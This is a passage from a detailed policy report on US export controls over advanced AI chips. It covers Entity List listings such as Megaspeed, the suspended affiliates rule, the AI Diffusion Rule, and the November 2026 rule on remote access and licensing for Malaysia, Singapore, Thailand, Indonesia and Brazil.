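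A listing covers the companies it names, under any aliases it gives, whenever one of them is a party to a transaction. This applies even if an unlisted company places the order, because the listed company may still be receiving or using the goods. Exporters screen customers by name and address, so the details of an entry matter. 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026) reports that Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies that BIS listed under Malaysia in November. The disagreement may arise because one of the three is called PT Megaspeed International, and "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

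#### Listing an address

BIS can also list an address without a company name. It does this when several listed companies share an address, or when it knows where the goods are going but not who is there. The licence requirement for the items in the entry then applies to every company using the address. BIS first did this in June 2024, with addresses in Hong Kong. This is useful against shell companies, because registering a new name at the same office doesn't avoid the requirement.

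Colocation sites are a harder case because unrelated companies share them. Listing the building's address would restrict the suspect tenant under any name, along with every other tenant that uses that address. BIS can remove an address if, for example, the companies there learn to comply or begin screening their clients properly. The possibility of removal gives the building's owner a reason to find out who its tenants are.

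#### The 50 per cent affiliates rule

A listed company can also buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule of September 2025, which automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS counts indirect stakes and adds together the stakes of different listed owners. If two listed companies held 30 and 25 per cent of a Thai provider, the rule would cover the provider. It would not cover a provider whose only listed owner held 49 per cent, even if that owner controlled the board.

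The affiliates rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is due to return on that date unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the US-China trade truce, so the rule's future may depend more on trade talks between the two countries than on its value for enforcement.

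The suspension of the affiliates rule left a gap in the Megaspeed listing. The rule would have covered every company below Swiftdata, Megaspeed's sole owner, because Swiftdata is on the list. Without it, BIS had to name each company individually. Of the seven companies BIS listed, one is Megaspeed itself, one is its owner and one belongs to Alibaba, so at most four are Megaspeed subsidiaries. Cheong and Liang counted seven subsidiaries, so if their count is still right, at least three are not on the list. If BIS finds an unlisted subsidiary that it considers a front, it can write to exporters about it.

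### Penalties and prosecution

Civil and criminal cases punish violations, so the government has to prove that one took place. In a civil case, BIS brings charges before an administrative law judge, unless the company settles first, as most do. BIS has to show that the violation more likely than not happened, but generally does not have to show intent. The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, set the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers the second figure is greater, so an unlawful sale worth $100 million could bring a penalty of $200 million.

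Collecting a fine from a foreign company with no American assets is difficult. A denial order avoids this problem because it works through suppliers, who refuse to deal with the company. BIS imposed a seven-year order on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, in April 2018, after ZTE broke a settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American components and stopped its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow. A cloud provider that already has its chips would be much less vulnerable than a manufacturer that needs new parts every day.

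The Justice Department brings criminal cases. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully, and the 2018 Act allows up to 20 years in prison. These cases can take years and need a defendant whom the court can reach. A judge in New York cannot jail a director who stays in Kuala Lumpur unless Malaysia extradites the director. This helps explain why most of the guilty pleas so far have come from traders, some of them in the United States, and not from the managers of Asian data centres.

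The government can use several instruments at once. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that the investigations of Megaspeed in Singapore and the United States continued after the listing. Prosecutors sometimes prefer other agencies to wait, to avoid alerting a suspect, but it is not publicly known whether that delayed Megaspeed's listing.

### What a listing does to a provider that already owns its chips

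Suppose a Malaysian provider with a Malaysian owner runs 1,000 Nvidia servers in Johor and rents half of them to a company in Hangzhou. BIS then puts the provider on the Entity List on the terms it used for the seven companies in November 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that those terms require a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, and that BIS presumes it will refuse applications.

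The provider can no longer expect to buy advanced chips lawfully from a seller in any country, because US law covers those chips wherever they are made. It would have needed a licence for them anyway since the five-country rule took effect, but approval was uncertain before the listing and now the application will probably be refused. The listing also extends the licence requirement to everything else under the regulations, including many spare parts and some software. Repairs become difficult too, because if the provider sends a faulty board to Taiwan, the workshop needs a licence to send it back.

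The 1,000 servers keep running because a listing restricts transactions, and the provider has already completed this one. BIS can't use the list to switch the servers off or make the provider return them, and the listing doesn't stop the company in Hangzhou from using its half. The provider also keeps its building, electricity supply and bank accounts, since the Entity List does not freeze assets as Treasury sanctions can.

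The provider might try to sell its servers to an unlisted company in Malaysia. The Entity List applies when the listed company buys, receives or uses the goods, so it would not by itself stop the provider from selling them. The sale could still be unlawful if the provider had acquired the servers illegally or knew that they were going on to China. Since November 2026, the country-wide restriction has also required a licence for such a sale because the buyer is in Malaysia, unless the buyer is American.

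Over time the listing does more damage, as parts fail and competitors install newer chips. But if 5 per cent of the remaining servers broke down beyond local repair each year, about 770 of the 1,000 would still be working after five years, and by then the customer in Hangzhou would have had most of their useful life. A denial order would be harsher, because its standard terms also restrict others from servicing equipment the company already has, but it would still leave the servers running.

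A listing is much more effective against a provider that is still growing than against one that has finished buying. Megaspeed had reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. By the time BIS listed the company, Nvidia had refused to sell to it for 17 months, so for new Nvidia chips, the listing mainly blocked purchases from other sellers.

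### Listings over AI chips before November 2026

BIS is not known to have put any Southeast Asian cloud provider on the Entity List over AI chips before 23 November 2026. Megaspeed, the most obvious candidate, was not on the list on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*. Citing Reuters, Faisal (2026) says in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* that Megaspeed's listing later that month was the first addition of any kind since October 2025.

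BIS thus appears to have added no companies from any country for about thirteen months. During that time, the press reported the Indosat deal and prosecutors brought the Supermicro case. The gap overlaps with the trade truce and the suspension of the affiliates rule, which suggests that BIS held back for diplomatic reasons, although the timing alone does not prove it. Throughout the gap, BIS may have been sending exporters letters, which can stay private.

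BIS turned to country-wide licensing without first listing providers in the region and finding that this failed, which matters for the argument that a government should act against the provider first. It published the five-country rule on 19 November and listed the seven companies four days later. By then, prosecutors had brought cases against individuals, and Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed. The country-wide requirement was already in force when BIS made its first known listing of a Southeast Asian provider over AI chips.

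## Country-wide restrictions from 2023 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had used country-wide licensing for AI chips well before November 2026. In 2023, it extended the licensing requirement to more than 40 countries and enforced it. It tried to apply the requirement worldwide in January 2025 and drafted a version for Malaysia and Thailand that summer, but enforced neither.

### How a destination licence works

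Suppose a data centre in Kazakhstan orders servers from a maker in Taiwan, and US rules require a licence to send advanced chips to Kazakhstan. The server maker must apply for the licence and tell BIS what it is shipping, to whom and for what use. If the data centre later wants to sell some of the servers to another Kazakh company, that is an in-country transfer, and the data centre must apply.

BIS consults other departments, chiefly State, Defense and Energy. They consider who owns the buyer, what it will do with the chips and whether the chips might end up elsewhere. The 2021 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* also requires BIS to refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industry. BIS cannot charge a fee, and it must give reasons for a refusal. Congress has said that decisions should generally take no more than 30 days, but this does not bind BIS.

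The chances of approval depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license unless it has a reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default outcome. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the exporter can show why the shipment should be an exception. None of these policies determines the outcome of a particular application or guarantees a quick decision.

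The policy can differ even for the same chip and destination. Under the January 2026 rule for China, BIS reviews some applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, according to Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 does not. This case-by-case review covers only shipments from the United States. If the owner of an H200 already in Malaysia applies to send it to China, BIS still reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

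Licence exceptions matter as much as the review policy, because an exporter who qualifies for one does not have to apply for a licence. An exception can depend on the type of chip, the quantity or the buyer's nationality. Even a requirement that covers every country may have little effect on a country where nearly all buyers qualify for an exception.

### What the law requires BIS to find

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its power to restrict exports to a country. The Act, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, lets the Commerce Secretary require licences "as appropriate" and create exceptions to them. The Secretary does not have to find that a country has diverted goods or is likely to.

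Other parts of the Act do require findings. Before the government lists a foreign person or an end use, it must determine that the person or use is a threat to national security and foreign policy. The Act also requires a licence to export certain goods to a country if the Secretary of State determines that its government has repeatedly supported terrorism and that the goods could add significantly to its military potential or its ability to support terrorism. For any other country, the Act requires no finding. BIS therefore needs less of a factual basis to require licences for all of Malaysia than to put one Malaysian company on the Entity List.

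The Act does set general limits. It says the United States should use export controls only after fully considering the effect on its own economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy. It also says multilateral controls are the most effective kind and tells the president to seek other governments' cooperation. A company would struggle to enforce these provisions in court, because the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public consultation and judicial review. BIS must notify two congressional committees and explain its reasons before it amends the regulations, but it does not need their consent.

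The text of BIS's rules is the best guide to what it has treated as grounds for restricting a country, because the law requires so little.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS announced two rules on 17 October 2023 to tighten its year-old controls on China, and they took effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). One rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips beyond China and Macau to most of Country Group D.

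The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to "further impair diversion channels through third countries", particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS later had much the same concerns about Southeast Asia.

However, BIS chose the countries using lists it had drawn up for other purposes. The rule covered every country in groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (US arms embargoes), except a few close partners that also appear in other groups. It therefore covered Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic, where a large cluster of AI chips is unlikely to be hidden. BIS cited the risk of diversion but published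 no finding about chips in any of these countries.

This method missed Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS relied mainly on the headquarters test.

#### How heavy the requirement was

The formal burden was moderate for most of the added countries. Outside the arms-embargoed group, BIS applied a presumption of approval unless the buyer fell under the headquarters test, in which case it applied a presumption of denial. For example, BIS would by default approve a Saudi telecoms company's order for servers but deny the same order from the Saudi subsidiary of a Beijing company.

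A new exception to the licence requirement, called Notified Advanced Computing, covered less powerful data-centre chips, as well as powerful chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in high-end gaming cards. Exporters could send these to Saudi Arabia without a licence and without notifying BIS, provided they were not for military use. For China, they had to notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The licence requirement for Saudi Arabia therefore mainly affected the most powerful data-centre chips.

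BIS also required exporters to print the chips' control classification on the commercial invoice. This helped foreign buyers follow the reexport rules and made it harder for violators to claim ignorance.

#### Objections and outcome

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, warned in October 2023 that overly broad unilateral controls could push foreign customers towards other suppliers without making the United States safer. Nvidia told investors that it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was strong. Companies had made a similar complaint about the 2022 controls on China, with one commenter telling BIS that acting alone would alienate allies and trading partners.

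BIS replied to those earlier comments in the same document that added the new countries. It said it had chosen focused controls to avoid harming civilian trade, even though they can be more complex than controls on an entire country. BIS evidently did not regard its new rule as a blanket restriction, and the presumption of approval gave some support to that view.

The rule restricted the Gulf states more in practice than its text suggested. The presumption of approval was still in place but set no deadline, and Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed approvals of large chip shipments to the Middle East while they reviewed the security risks of AI development there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. By then the US government had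 negotiated for two years with the Gulf governments and companies over security conditions and ties to China.

The October 2023 rule thus gave the United States leverage over governments that badly wanted chips. It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced diversion. There is no reliable count of chips smuggled through the Gulf before and after the rule, and a drop there could mean that smugglers had moved to countries not on the list.

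### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world but relaxed this requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which lawyers called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
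|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan | An exception removed the need for a licence for most buyers |
| 2 | Every country not in the other tiers | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then presumption of denial |
| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

Besides stopping smugglers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted the rule to build "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The rule was designed to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

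BIS chose the 18 partners partly because it trusted their safeguards against diversion. Countries that were neither partners nor under an arms embargo went into the middle tier by default. Switzerland and Portugal both faced a cap, although BIS made no accusation against either. The five countries that BIS would restrict in November 2026 all faced a cap too.

#### The caps

Each country in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The cap allowed about 49,900 H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, but only about 21,900 of the later, more powerful B200s. Megaspeed's reported purchases, spread over several countries, totaled more than twice the H200 limit.

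There were several ways to get more:

- A government could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 per cent, as LexBlog reports, if it reached an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.
- A company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, although it could put no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one middle-tier country.
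- A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a separate authorisation with its own, larger limits.
- A small buyer could use an exception for up to 26.9 million TPP, a figure given by JD Supra. That is about 1,700 H200s, and the limit applied to each buyer each year.

The small-buyer exception let universities and start-ups buy chips without applying for a licence, and those chips did not count towards the national cap. But shell companies could use the exception to get around the cap. Thirty of them, each buying just under the exception's annual limit, could together import about as many chips in one year as the cap allowed a whole country in three. Anthropic, an American AI company that supported the rule, asked BIS to lower the limit for this reason.

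#### Objections

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would harm innovation and economic growth worldwide. Microsoft, which builds data centres in many of the capped countries, asked the new administration to remove the quantity limits, saying the limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, which is a reason to be cautious about their forecasts but not to dismiss them.

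*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out that India and the Solomon Islands had the same allocation, and predicted a "compliance nightmare" for everyone, including BIS. Officials would have had to keep a running total for well over a hundred countries, and an exporter signing a contract could not have been sure that its customer's country would still have room under the cap.

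Governments objected mainly to their ranking. Only 10 of the 27 members of the European Union were in the top tier, although the EU is a single market in which goods normally move freely. The European Commission said it was concerned and argued that letting the whole bloc buy American chips without limits was in America's interest. Poland, a NATO member that had been spending heavily on American weapons, also protested its place in the middle tier.

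#### The decision not to enforce it

Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would work on a replacement, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Kharon reports that BIS echoed critics in saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

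Exporters never had to comply with the caps, so the rule provides no evidence on whether country-wide licensing reduces smuggling. It does show how much resentment such licensing can cause when it covers friendly countries that have done nothing to warrant it. A narrower rule, aimed at countries where investigators had found suspicious shipments, would have been easier to defend.

### The July 2025 draft for Malaysia and Thailand

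On 4 July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted such a rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, and officials planned to issue it together with the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. The department did not publish the draft, so its contents are known only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said it could still change.

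According to those sources, the aim was to stop China from getting chips through intermediaries in Malaysia and Thailand. Officials had picked the two countries because they suspected diversion there. Of the earlier rules, one had relied on a list made for another purpose, and the other had applied to a residual category that covered most of the world.

On the public record, the draft was based on suspected diversion. The Singapore fraud case and the Megaspeed inquiry had given the suspicion some support by then, but no court had found that a Malaysian or Thai data centre had sent chips to China.

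Under the draft, companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping to Malaysia and Thailand without a licence for several months after publication. An American cloud company would thus have had time to apply for licences before its building work stalled, while a local provider buying from a seller outside those countries might have needed a licence at once. Other exemptions would have protected supply chains, since many chipmakers package and test their products in Southeast Asia.

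Malaysia's trade ministry responded that the technology industry needed clear and consistent policies, and the Thai government said it was waiting for details. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already said in May that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He argued that Nvidia's newest systems were too heavy to smuggle easily, since a full rack weighs well over a tonne. This argument is weak because smugglers can ship a rack as ordinary freight under false papers, and many of the chips in the known cases were in much smaller servers.

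Ten days after the Bloomberg report, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for exports of American AI chips. BIS did not issue the draft. The United States was negotiating tariffs with Malaysia and Thailand that summer, which may have been a reason to hold the draft back, although officials have not confirmed this. For another sixteen months, exporters could sell advanced chips to locally owned providers in both countries without a licence, unless they knew of a prohibited user or use.

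## The US rule of November 2026 for five countries

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand, an idea it had previously shelved, and for Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. The requirement is part of the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect the day it appeared in the Federal Register. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change the rule.

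The rule contains two controls on AI chips, which BIS calls "Super Intelligence" chips. One applies to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. The other applies to chips going to the five countries, whoever will use them. The rule's title refers only to the first, and much of the commentary also emphasises it. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the rule as a restriction on China's remote access to computing power, with consequences for industry and for competition between the US and China.

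### The control on rented computing power

Under the first control, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. So does indirect access, which means the control still applies if the provider rents to a Singapore reseller that serves a company in Hangzhou.

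BIS still regulates the chips, but now requires a licence for using them to rent out computing power in this way. It did not declare the rental itself an export. The seller has to apply for the licence if the chips are new. For chips already in place, BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of use. If a Thai provider has been serving local banks and starts renting 20 million TPP to a Chinese developer, the provider itself needs a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the provider had no part in the original sale.

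The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's older position on remote computing. Ordinary commercial rental below the threshold still needs no licence under this control.

The control covers advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It also covers products that contain such chips but that BIS classifies under another heading, such as encryption equipment. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Foreign-made goods are normally exempt from US rules if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but BIS removed that exemption where someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. In that case, a French server that contains one American AI chip is covered, even if the chip accounts for little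 of the server's price.

The control applies when the customer has its headquarters in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS wrote that it covers data centres "wherever located", which includes places like Johor and Helsinki. Some press reports have misdescribed this. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says that the control applies to data centres in the embargoed countries. A control on data centres in China would have changed very little, because exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips there since 2022.

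### What 12 million TPP means in chips

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips needed to pass the threshold. Nvidia's H100, its main AI chip of 2023, has the same TPP as the H200. Newer chips are faster, so fewer of them are needed. These figures come from Nvidia's published peak speeds:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
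|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | About 40,000 | About 300 | Five racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | About 140,000 | About 86 | Two racks of 72 chips |

The 32 racks of GB200 servers that Indosat reportedly bought for a Shanghai customer total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. A similar deal today would need a licence under this control. A provider could still set aside four racks for Chinese customers, worth about $12.5 million at the price Indosat paid, and stay below the threshold.

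A customer could do serious work with that much computing power, though not at the frontier. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The run used about 2.8 million chip-hours and took a little under two months. On 757 chips, just under the threshold, the same run would take about five months if the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. The threshold would therefore slow a developer trying to reproduce a good model from 2024, and would be a much greater obstacle to training a leading model of 2026.

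#### Linked data centres

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", so a provider can't avoid the control just by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents 5 million TPP to Chinese customers from each of three sites in Johor, Batam and Bangkok. It needs a licence if it runs the sites as one system, because the total is 15 million, but if it runs them separately, each site is below the threshold.

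The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. This would be lawful, and it would still make it harder for a customer to train one large model, because that is difficult across sites that do not work together. But a customer that only wants to run finished models for its users could manage well with several small rentals.

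It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all customers combined. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies" from the restricted countries, while its explanation refers to access for "an entity". A provider that rents 2 million TPP to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies would exceed the threshold under the first wording but not the second. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and how usage is aggregated key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

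### Recommendation systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from the control on rented computing power. Online shops use these systems to suggest products, and social media companies use them to choose what to show each user. BIS says they do not pose the same national security threat.

This exception could be very large in Southeast Asia because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the main Chinese customer of two of the region's biggest operators. ByteDance runs some of the world's most heavily used recommender systems but also develops language models, and the same chips could rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To use the exception, a provider needs to know what its customer is running, which customers usually regard as confidential. The provider would probably have to rely on a contractual promise, perhaps with some monitoring of chip use.

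### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain a licence. Companies with pending or continuing chip sales get a conditional 30-day allowance for certain shipments already on their way. Johnson incorrectly reports that the 90 days are for these companies.

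A provider must obtain the licence, not just apply for it, within the 90 days. BIS has no binding time limit for its decisions, so a provider that applies promptly could still miss the deadline. BIS says it will decide applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it set in 2023 for chips sold to Chinese-owned subsidiaries. If that presumption still applies, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a large number of chips in Malaysia than of buying them.

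Providers that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". Like an Entity List designation, these restrictions would affect only future purchases, so the threat should most worry providers that are still expanding.

#### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also commented in the rule on whether earlier data-centre arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster considers these comments contestable, and providers can cite the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014.

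The disagreement could arise from the word "for" in the rule. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that a licence was already necessary to supply advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in the restricted countries. If "for" means only that such an entity receives the chips, a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented them to Alibaba did nothing wrong. If it also covers chips that a provider bought to serve a particular Chinese customer, the seller may have needed a licence all along. The narrower reading fits better with BIS's own opinions and with its decision that a new control was needed.

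The answer matters to providers deciding whether to apply, because an application for an existing rental would tell BIS who the customer is and how much computing power it uses. If BIS regards the original supply of the chips as a violation, the application may give it evidence against the provider or its supplier. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, so even a provider that relied in good faith on the old opinions has reason to worry.

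### The licence requirement for the five countries

Since 19 November 2026, the second control has required a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. The exception for recommender systems applies only to the rental control, so a social media company's local supplier cannot use it to avoid this one.

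Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores the earlier licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The five countries therefore join a larger set, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, for which BIS first required licences in 2023.

BIS will consider applications for the five countries individually, in light of US national security interests, according to *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* (Lucas, 2026). In 2023, BIS gave most buyers in Group D a presumption of approval. If BIS has restored that policy along with the licence requirement, a buyer in Singapore now faces a less favourable review than a buyer in Vietnam, even though Vietnam is in Group D and Singapore is not. It will be unclear how severe the restriction is until BIS makes its first decisions.

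#### The exemption for American companies

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need the licence if the party shipping the chips reports to BIS. The reports are monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). They must identify the equipment, its processing capacity, the quantities, the recipients and the other parties to the transaction (Queiroz, 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*).

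The table shows how the two controls interact by setting out when different buyers would need a licence for a large order of chips, for a data centre in Johor and for one in Osaka. "Large rental" means renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or the other restricted countries, for something other than a recommender system.

| Buyer | Large rental? | Data centre in Johor | Data centre in Osaka |
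|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian or Japanese company | No | Licence | No licence |
| Malaysian or Japanese company | Yes | Licence | Licence |
| American company | No | No licence, but monthly reports | No licence |
| American company | Yes | Licence | Licence |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Either | Licence | Licence |

The July 2025 draft would have given companies from a few dozen friendly countries a temporary exemption. In the final version, the exemption has no time limit but covers only American companies, so a Japanese or Dutch operator in Johor does not qualify, even though its government is a US ally.

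The exemption is the hardest part of the rule to justify on security grounds alone. An American cloud company in Johor can rent 10 million TPP to a Chinese customer without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for its chips even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals. According to Lucas, the Brazilian software association ABES objected that the rule could create inequality between Brazilian and American companies. Queiroz notes that the requirement covers public institutions as well as private buyers, so a state laboratory needs a licence but an American multinational does not.

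A reasonable argument for the exemption is that the United States can more easily inspect, fine and prosecute companies based on its own territory, and that large American cloud companies have a lot to lose. But Hao Global, which admitted to smuggling Nvidia chips, was a Texas company. Its case shows that an American address can be useful to smugglers, though it doesn't prove that American data centres are a risk, because Hao Global was a trader and not a cloud provider. The monthly reports will help only if BIS checks them against the chips in the data centres.

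#### Adding more countries

The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The official consulted doesn't have to agree to the addition.

The Secretary can therefore restrict a whole country without the committee vote that BIS needs to put a single provider on the Entity List. The political consequences of restricting a country may deter officials more than the procedure does, but those who want to act quickly could find it more convenient to restrict the country than to list the provider.

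### Chip designers and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also affects companies that design chips but have other companies make them. Under an earlier rule, factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless its designer is on BIS's approved or authorised lists. They can overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the chip is less powerful.

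BIS has now removed some of those ways for designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips. These places include the five countries, so being on the list affects chip designers as well as data centres. A start-up in Singapore that designs processors for cameras may find it harder to get a factory in Taiwan to make them, even if it has never bought an Nvidia server. BIS says it wants oversight of companies in certain countries that try to use advanced factories elsewhere.

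BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of the most advanced closed models and several licence exceptions, but kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception. The repeal ended the worldwide licence requirement on the same day that the requirement for the five countries began. For American exporters as a whole, the regulations became less restrictive on paper but more restrictive in practice, because BIS had never enforced the part it repealed.

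### Why BIS chose these five countries

BIS's stated reason for the rule is the risk of diversion. In the summary, it says the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and in the explanation that follows it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different standards, since a country's risk could be higher than normal simply because it imports a lot of servers, and still be acceptable. BIS gives neither a measure of normal risk nor a level at which risk becomes unacceptable.

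The rule does not set out the evidence for each country separately, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The article also notes that BIS did not estimate how much of the problem licensing would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

BIS may have classified intelligence that it cannot publish. On the public record, the case for the five countries is uneven:

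- **Singapore** has a continuing fraud prosecution over servers worth about US$390 million, and is the home of Megaspeed.
- **Malaysia** was the next stop for the servers in the Singapore case, and a transit point in the Florida smuggling charges.
- **Thailand** appears in the same Florida charges, again as a transit point.
- **Indonesia** is known mainly for the Indosat deal, a rental that was lawful as reported.
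- **Brazil** has no known case.

There are at least formal allegations that smugglers used the territory of three of the countries. The evidence for Indonesia and Brazil is of Chinese demand for rented computing power. That may be enough for BIS, because Lucas says officials are concerned about Chinese companies using chips to get around restrictions, as well as about illegal shipment to China. Diversion includes unauthorised uses, and renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company without a licence is now one of them. BIS widened what can count as diversion when it created the rental control, so a country can present a diversion risk even if no chip leaves it.

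#### Brazil

Queiroz reports that the rule names no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gives no specific evidence of diversion in Brazil. He calls the listing preventive. Brazil is also the only one of the five countries outside Southeast Asia, so it cannot have been listed as a neighbour that the same smugglers would naturally use.

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely explanation for Brazil's inclusion is the TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the state of Ceará. The theory fits the structure of the rule well. If ByteDance bought the chips itself, the seller would need a licence under the headquarters test. But if a Brazilian developer bought them and rented them to ByteDance to run TikTok, neither the headquarters test nor the rental control would apply, because TikTok's feed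 is a recommender system. The country-wide requirement covers this arrangement, since the Brazilian developer needs a licence whatever the chips are for.

This is only an inference, and it leaves unclear why BIS chose this method. If BIS was concerned about one project, it could have written to Nvidia and the main server makers to tell them they needed a licence to supply it. BIS may have expected other Chinese-backed projects to follow in Brazil, which has been offering incentives to attract data centres. It may also have had reasons unrelated to Pecém.

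#### Who wrote the rule, and when

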